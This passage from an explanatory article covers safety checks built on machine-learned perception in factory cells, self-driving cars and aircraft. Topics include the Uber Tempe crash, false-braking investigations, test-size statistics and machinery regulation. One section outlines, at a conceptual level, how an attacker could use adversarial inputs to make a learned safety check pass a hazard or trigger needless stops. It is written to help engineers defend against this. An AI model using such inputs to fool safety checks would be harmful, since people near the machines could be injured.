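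When the one-second delay ended, the car was 0.2 seconds from the pedestrian. Under another rule, the software braked hard only if that would avoid a collision, not if it would only make one less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). Without the delay, the alert and slowdown would have come a second earlier, but the braking rule would still have prevented hard braking.

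Only the treatment of "other" was a permissive rule for an object that the software could not classify. Discarding past positions was a separate fault, which also spoiled predictions when the label was "vehicle" or "bicycle". The one-second delay was meant to reduce false alarms, and when it took effect, the software had labelled the pedestrian a bicycle and correctly predicted that she was in the car's path. In the Cruise accident, by contrast, the software never returned "unknown".

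A default-deny rule for "other" would have made the car slow down from 5.2 seconds before the impact, or at least plan for the object moving into its lane. But the label soon changed to "vehicle", and a rule based only on the current label would have let the car speed up again. A better rule would also treat an object as unknown if its label keeps changing.

The car's human operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also noted that people are very bad at watching for rare failures in an automated system. This weakens the case for a design that suppresses the machine's own response and relies on a person instead.

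Uber later removed the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It told the NTSB that the change had not increased hard braking from false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), so this does not show what would happen at the 45 mph limit of the road in Tempe.

### Needless braking on ordinary roads

Many ordinary cars and trucks can brake automatically, and thousands of drivers have complained that theirs did so for no reason. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has investigated several models. The figures below come from reports and allegations, not confirmed faults.

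| Vehicles | Reports | Reports of a crash | Reports of an injury | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | About 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 |
| Daimler trucks, 2017–2022 | 347 | 24 | 13 | More time for Daimler to answer questions, May 2026 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, 2017–2022 | 1,294 to NHTSA alone | 47 | 93 | Moved to a deeper investigation in April 2024 |
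| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–2022 | 475 | 3 | 3 | Moved to a deeper investigation in 2025 |

The Tesla case concerned braking while the driver was using cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within 1 to 3 seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. After Tesla updated its software in early 2022, complaints eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but added that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

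Daimler's trucks have a worse record. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) describes trucks that may misidentify an object and stop unexpectedly, endangering surrounding traffic. One report involved a death. Daimler says that most false activations are very short and slow the truck by 5 mph. In April 2026, NHTSA asked the company for detailed records, and its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA25006-01* (2026) extended the deadline for some of them.

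The Honda figures come from NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) and a later NHTSA notice on the Insight and Passport. Honda suggested that some CR-V and Accord customers had not understood the system's limits. According to NHTSA, many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal.

About 7% of the truck reports involve a crash, compared with none of the Tesla reports. These shares are not accident rates, since drivers are more likely to report a false alarm that ends in a crash, and the numbers leave out crashes that automatic braking prevented. But they support the earlier point that the loss from a refusal, S, depends heavily on the machine and its fallback. S is larger for a heavy truck that stops in traffic than for a car that slows briefly and has a driver who can override it.

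Emergency braking is normally default-allow, since the vehicle keeps going unless the system identifies something to brake for. A car that braked for every object it could not identify would have more false alarms. Ferreira and colleagues consider stopping for everything a sensor detects too conservative, because it would greatly reduce the car's availability.

Regulators have to consider both false alarms and missed hazards. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) covers false activation as well as the required braking performance. The rule set a deadline of September 2029, but *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes carmakers as unsure whether, when and in what form the rule will take effect.

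### Two aims for an attacker

An attacker who can influence what a sensor picks up may try to make an invalid output look valid. If this worked in the welding cell, the check would accept the report "cell clear" while a person was inside. Ferreira and colleagues describe adversarial inputs, familiar data deliberately altered to make a model fail with high confidence. They warn that these inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors, and they call for specific defences.

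If an attacker gets the check to return "valid" for a hazard, default-deny doesn't help, because the machine acts under either rule. But default-deny does block the easier attack of making the hazard unrecognisable, which would succeed under default-allow.

An attacker can also try to make valid outputs look unknown so that the machine stops, which security engineers call denial of service. Default-deny makes this possible because an "unknown" result is enough to stop the machine, whereas under default-allow the attacker would need the check to return "invalid". This attack is probably easier than making invalid outputs look valid, because an input can be unfamiliar in many more ways than it can resemble a valid case.

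A forced stop costs €50 at the welding cell, so 20 in a shift would cost €1,000. For the car on the motorway in the earlier example, each forced emergency stop costs €50,000 on average. Forced stops can also create a greater danger if they lead workers to bypass the check or an engineer to loosen its threshold, because the attacker may then no longer need to fool it.

Conformal calibration does not protect against this, because an attacker can choose inputs unlike those in the calibration runs. The cost rule has a similar weakness, because it assumes the attacker cannot influence how often unknown outputs occur or how many of them are invalid. Engineers should therefore also work out what would happen if someone triggered the fallback a hundred times in a day.

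### Reducing needless stops

A graded response makes each false alarm less disruptive. In *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Daimler about three levels of response in its trucks: a warning, partial braking and full braking. In Tempe, when the software first labelled the pedestrian "other", the car was about 100 m away at 45 mph (20 metres a second). Steady braking at about 2 m/s², less than a third of the software's 7 m/s² limit, would have stopped the car just before it reached her. If the object had been harmless, braking would have delayed the car by only a few seconds.

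Gentle braking works only if it starts early, and drivers may learn to override it if it happens often. For factory machines, the closest equivalent is a safe mode for setup and troubleshooting, such as slow movement that continues only while a worker holds down a button. Such a mode removes one of the main reasons workers bypass guards, but slow movement can still injure someone.

A second, independent sensor can reduce false alarms or missed hazards, but a simple rule for combining the two sensors does not reduce both. Suppose two sensors each miss 1% of hazards and wrongly refuse 5% of valid outputs, with independent errors.

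| Rule for starting the machine | Hazards missed | Valid outputs refused |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 5% |
| Both sensors must report "clear" | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Either sensor may report "clear" | 1.99% | 0.25% |

Requiring both sensors to agree also makes it harder for an attacker to pass off a hazard as valid, since the attacker has to fool both. But it makes forcing a stop easier, because disturbing either sensor is enough. A compromise is to consult the second sensor only after an "unknown" verdict, as in the earlier cost comparison. This can resolve many false alarms, but it doesn't catch hazards that the first check missed.

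The car in Tempe came with an independent safeguard, Volvo's own emergency braking. Uber had switched it off during self-driving tests, partly because Volvo's radars and Uber's could interfere with each other. When the British testing organisation Thatcham Research repeated the situation with a dummy and a standard car of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber later changed the frequency of its radars so that both systems could run together.

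People are more likely to accept a stop if they can see the reason for it. The heat map in the welding cell shows the reason, but telling a Honda owner that the braking was normal doesn't explain why the car braked. The display should also distinguish an unfamiliar object from a dirty lens or a delayed image. But an explanation can mislead. If a heat map highlights a harmless reflection, a worker may release the machine without noticing the drill beside it.

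Sometimes a person will need to overrule the check. An official override is safer than a hidden bypass if it requires an inspection, applies to a single start, and logs who used it and why. A permanent bypass is particularly dangerous because, as DGUV points out, it also endangers people who don't know about it. The log can show which conditions cause the most false alarms, and a sudden cluster of refusals may be a sign of an attack.

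An override is default-allow while it lasts, and the person using it may underestimate the danger, as the operators in the 2006 study did. The log is useless unless somebody reads it and acts on it. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely looked at the recordings. Managers' attitudes seem to matter too. In the DGUV survey, companies whose managers tolerated bypassing had defeated safeguards on an estimated 33% of their machines, compared with 22.9% in the other companies.

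## Testing the check before relying on it

Published results come from other machines, lighting and objects, so a factory has to test a learned check on its own machine before relying on it. The National Academies recommend giving this testing to a separate team that decides which data to collect. The people who built the check would probably test it on situations they had already thought of.

### An acceptance procedure

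The team starts by writing down the hazard and the operating domain. For the welding cell, the hazard is that the press starts while a person or a loose object is inside. The domain includes the camera's position, the state of the lamps, the amount of smoke and the products on the line. The National Academies suggest dividing the domain into a catalogue of scenarios and measuring error rates in each. One scenario for the cell might be "first start after maintenance, one lamp out". An average over all scenarios could hide one in which the check misses nearly everything. The National Academies also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently. If the requirements differ a lot, at least one team has probably overlooked something.

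Next, before anyone sees a result, the team sets the permitted rates of missed hazards and false alarms. The cost rule gave a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the chance that something is inside when the press starts. In the earlier example, something was inside at 10 of every 1,000 requests, so a check that missed 0.1% of hazards would start the press on a hazard about once in 100,000 requests. The permitted miss rate is therefore 0.1%. For false alarms, suppose the owner accepts refusals of up to 1% of clear starts. Together with the frequency of hazards, these two rates determine how much the check improves safety and how much it reduces availability.

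The team then sets aside whole kinds of hazard that nobody may use to train networks, set the threshold or choose between networks. If the builders have already used drills, testing with new pictures of drills shows only whether the check recognises drills. The best pair of networks in the factory-cell study would need new objects for its acceptance test, because the researchers chose it by its scores on the old ones.

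A team can also use held-back hazards to test whether more training data would help. The National Academies describe training a novelty detector on increasing numbers of known novelties and plotting its errors on others it has not seen. A team might train on 5 kinds of object, then 10, then 20. If the errors are still falling at 20, training on more kinds would probably reduce them further, and the team can extend the curve to estimate by how much.

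After that, the team tests the check and the fallback together, including the start-up and recovery tests described earlier. If the press moves despite a correct refusal, the team counts it as a missed hazard. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, recommend simulation for running a chosen set of difficult scenarios. Physical tests cost more and cover fewer situations, but they can reveal effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays.

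Testing the whole system also catches differences between a design and its description. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) simulate a convoy of vehicles that switches to a simpler form of cruise control when an image of a traffic sign looks unfamiliar. Their formula flags an image if any of its three colour channels looks unusual, but they write in one sentence of the explanation that all three must, so a programmer could build either version from the paper. If each channel wrongly looked unusual in 1% of familiar images, independently of the others, the first version would flag about 3% of familiar images and the second one in a million.

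Finally, the check runs on live images but does not control the machine, while workers continue with the existing procedure. The team records each verdict and compares it with what was in the cell, so somebody has to look inside before every start during the trial. If they look only when the check refuses, the team will record every false alarm but no missed hazards.

At 100 starts a day, such a trial covers 1,000 clear starts in about ten days, although it should last long enough to include different seasons and products. It provides much less evidence about missed hazards, because only about one start a day would involve a hazard. Collecting 3,000 real hazards would take more than eight years, so most of the invalid cases have to be staged. The trial also can't show whether workers will bypass the check, since its refusals don't yet stop anyone's work.

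### How many cases are enough

If a check misses a share p of hazards and the test cases are independent, the chance that it misses none of n cases is

(1 − p)^n.

If a check has a miss rate of p = 0.1%, its chance of passing a test of n = 3,000 cases with no misses is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A check with a higher miss rate would be less likely to pass, so a pass supports a miss rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, a test needs about 3/p cases to support a miss rate below p at this confidence level.

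The test can continue after a single miss if the team has planned for one. The table shows how many cases the team needs to reach the same conclusion.

| Misses allowed | Independent invalid cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

The team has to choose a row before testing. If it plans for 3,000 cases, sees a miss and then keeps adding cases until the results look acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. If the builders use a missed case to improve the check, that case becomes training data, and the next test needs new cases.

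A check also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. With a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, it would get through 3,000 cases without a miss only 22% of the time, compared with 74% at a true rate of 0.01%. A larger test that allows a few misses is less likely to fail an adequate check by chance.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. The check can refuse at most 4 of 1,000 independent clear starts if the test is to support a false-alarm rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

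Machine safety targets are often much stricter than 0.1%. Suppose a hazard that will injure a person unless the check catches it occurs once an hour, and dangerous failures must happen less than once per million hours. The check may miss at most one hazard in a million, so the test needs about three million independent cases without a miss. Collecting them would take about 340 years if they occurred naturally, or almost six years if testers staged one every minute, day and night.

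### When 3,000 pictures amount to 30 cases

The calculation assumes that each case gives new information. Suppose a tester puts a drill on the floor and takes 100 pictures, then repeats this with 29 other arrangements, for a total of 3,000 pictures. If the check overlooks the drill in one picture, it will probably overlook it in the other 99 pictures of that arrangement. In the extreme case where the check gives the same result for all 100 pictures of an arrangement, the test contains only 30 independent cases, and a perfect score supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 9.5%.

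To get closer to 3,000 independent cases, the testers have to vary the object, its position, the lighting, the robots' positions and the day. Even then, the cases may cover only a few kinds of hazard. If they involve ten kinds of object and the check catches all of them, it could still fail on up to 26% of kinds at the same level of confidence. That figure assumes the testers drew the ten kinds at random from everything that might ever turn up in the cell, which nobody can do.

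Suppose that 98% of future hazards resemble those in the test and that the check catches them all. The other 2% are of kinds that nobody thought of, and the check misses half of them. The overall miss rate is then 1%, ten times the limit, and testing with more drills or brushes would not have revealed it. The National Academies explain that every estimate of a novelty detector's error rate assumes that known novelties are representative of future ones, and that nobody can test this assumption before deployment.

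For machines in open surroundings, the National Academies call for engineers to keep collecting data on each new kind of object after deployment and to retrain the system with it. But a retrained model is a new check, and the test results of an earlier version don't automatically apply to it. The same is true after someone changes the threshold or moves the camera. The factory should keep some test cases out of every round of retraining, or it will eventually have no unseen cases left to test with.

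### Sharing the burden with a conventional safeguard

An independent safeguard can make the strict target achievable. Suppose a laser scanner also monitors the cell and misses one hazard in 1,000. If the check also misses one in 1,000, and its misses are independent of the scanner's, both will miss the same hazard one time in a million. The check then needs about 3,000 test cases instead of three million.

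A fence helps by making hazards rarer. If it keeps people out, so that the check has to catch somebody only once in 1,000 hours, a miss rate of 0.1% again gives one dangerous failure in a million hours. The fence doesn't have to recognise anything, so it can't fail by misidentifying an unfamiliar object. However, the calculation no longer holds if workers bypass the door's interlock, as they often do with safeguards on other machines.

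The scanner's benefit depends heavily on its failures being independent of the camera's. If one hazard in 10,000 gets past both devices, perhaps because thick smoke blocks both, the combined miss rate is at least 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the target. If the second device is another learned model, it may share many of the first one's mistakes, as in the experiments by Zoppi and colleagues. Egawa and Mariani list ways to make such models differ, including separate teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. A team should still measure how often both devices miss the same hazard where it can.

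### From a safety target to a model's error rate

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works in the opposite direction, starting with a safety target and deriving the error rate that a network may have. Its example is an aircraft emergency braking system that uses a camera to look for No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis. The analysis covers the system's alert to the pilots but not its automatic braking. Because the pilots are still the main safeguard, a failed alert counts as a minor failure, which is limited to one per 1,000 flight hours.

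Based on an analysis of everything that could cause a failed alert, the sign detector's share of this limit is 4 failures per 10,000 flights. A flight passes two such signs on average, so the target is 2 failures per 10,000 encounters.

The system has to detect a sign within 85 m. At the top taxiing speed of about 15.4 metres a second, a pilot who reacts in 3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs roughly 66 m to stop. That leaves 19 m, or about 1.2 seconds, for the 12 images on which the system bases its decision. It confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so 7 misses mean no alert. If the network misses a share p of images, independently, the chance of no alert is the sum of

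C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i)

for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The target of 2 in 10,000 corresponds to a p of about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which lowers the chance of no alert to about 0.5 in 10,000.

The safety system's required rate is lenient enough to allow a network that misses one image in ten, because the pilots share the responsibility and the system needs only half of the images.

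The requirement also determines the size of the test. Pai allows the measured miss rate to differ from the true one by 1.2 percentage points, half of the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger difference. A general formula for the number of samples is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the permitted difference (0.012) and δ is the chance of exceeding it (0.001). The result is at least 26,393 independent samples. The formula holds for any distribution of errors, so it tends to demand more samples than necessary.

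The weak point is the assumption that the 12 images are independent, since a moving camera takes them all within about a second. Suppose the network finds 90% of signs in all 12 images and the other 10% in none of them, perhaps because those signs are dirty. It meets the 10% requirement for single images, but the pilots get no alert at one sign in ten, a rate 500 times the target.

Pai acknowledges that video images are not independent. Engineers use the binomial formula only to set the requirements, which they must then verify on data with realistic correlations. One requirement is the original target of 2 failures in 10,000 whole encounters, which the network with the dirty signs would not meet. Testing that requirement directly with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent encounters with no failures.

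The example also assumes that the camera works and that nothing else in view resembles a No Entry sign. It leaves out false alerts, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

### What the rules require

None of the main rules for machinery appears to explicitly require a machine to reject outputs that its safety check cannot classify as valid or invalid, although part of European Union law comes close.

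ISO 13849, a widely used standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sets performance levels according to how often a dangerous failure may occur. Level d, for example, permits between one dangerous failure in 10 million hours and one in a million hours. The standard mainly covers faults, such as a broken wire or a programming error. An unfamiliar picture is not a fault in this sense, because the camera, computer and software may all be working as designed. Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues, who work for two German occupational safety bodies, write in *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* (2021) that it remains to be determined whether this and similar standards are adequate for software that uses AI.

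ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, deals with AI in safety functions directly. It observes that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. As a technical report, it offers information and sets no binding requirements. Egawa and Mariani describe three designs from a late draft:

- A conventional backup takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions. The backup can simply be to do nothing, if that is safe.
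- A supervisor restricts the AI component to a set of actions known to be safe.
- Several different models vote, if neither of the other designs is possible.

The backup design resembles a learned check with a fallback, but its wording is closer to default-allow because an unknown condition may leave the AI component in control. The supervisor denies actions by default, but it can still permit the wrong action if it relies on a mistaken report that the cell is clear.

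ISO/IEC registered a project for a successor, TS 22440, in May 2024. Its first part is titled "Requirements", so it may go further than the report. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series covers the same topics, including using conventional safety functions to protect a system that contains AI.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is binding law and applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 kept this date but require the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

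The regulation places safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning in a high-risk category. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body must assess everything in this category. A check that stopped learning before it left the supplier may not count as self-evolving, but it could still fall under another category, protective devices that detect people. The Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) notes that manufacturers can assess these devices themselves if they follow a harmonised standard that covers the requirements. But EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that no harmonised machinery standards for AI are available yet, so manufacturers may not be able to assess a learned person detector themselves.

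The regulation's closest rule to default-deny is that protective devices "shall remain fully effective or give a stop command". One could argue that a check facing an unfamiliar object is no longer fully effective and must therefore stop the machine. A manufacturer could reply that the device is working as designed and that the rule concerns breakdowns. The regulation's requirements for control systems do not mention unknown outputs, so the text alone does not settle which reading is right.

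Other provisions require that users be able to test the safety functions where applicable, which supports the kind of acceptance test described above. Neither operators nor the machine itself may change settings in a way that could create a hazard. A check that automatically recalibrates its threshold could break this rule.

### Keeping the model outside the safety function

Some engineers think a learned model should have no part in the certified safety function. *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?*, a white paper from the industrial automation maker Omron, gives two reasons. An AI system's outputs can vary, so it is hard to tell whether the system is working normally or has failed. Safety engineers also usually assume a constant failure rate during operation, whereas a model's error rate changes with its inputs. Omron concludes that, for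 now, AI should be used only in functions that do not affect safety.

The argument about varying outputs is weak for a model that has stopped learning because, as Pai points out, such a model always gives the same response to an identical input. Its mistakes are therefore repeatable, but they are no easier to find. The argument about error rates is much stronger. Pai can treat the miss rate as constant only while the mix of inputs stays the same, and a new kind of object changes that mix.

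Mattiuzzo and colleagues are less absolute, and judge a learned model by whether engineers can assess it and what limits its effects. They accept a simple learned decision tree that looks for sensor faults in a die-casting plant and triggers a safe stop. People can inspect the tree's rules, and it does not change during operation. They also accept a driverless vehicle that learns its own routes, provided that conventional sensors and software prevent collisions. If a model that nobody can interpret also controls the vehicle's speed and keeps learning, they conclude that proven methods can no longer assess the risk.

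For models too complex for those methods, Mattiuzzo and colleagues describe a possible solution from nuclear technology and aerospace. The manufacturer argues that the system is safe using several kinds of evidence, such as tests, monitoring during operation and the system's development process. This provides strong circumstantial evidence but no proof, and they caution that someone must first show that the criteria for such arguments are complete and reliable.

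The welding cell avoids much of this dispute because its check can stop the machine but cannot override the doors or emergency stops. The manufacturer can certify the cell without relying on the check, so 3,000 varied test cases would be good evidence for it as an additional layer of protection. If the factory later removed a fence because the camera seemed to work well, the check would have to provide the protection the fence had provided, and the required number of cases could rise into the millions.
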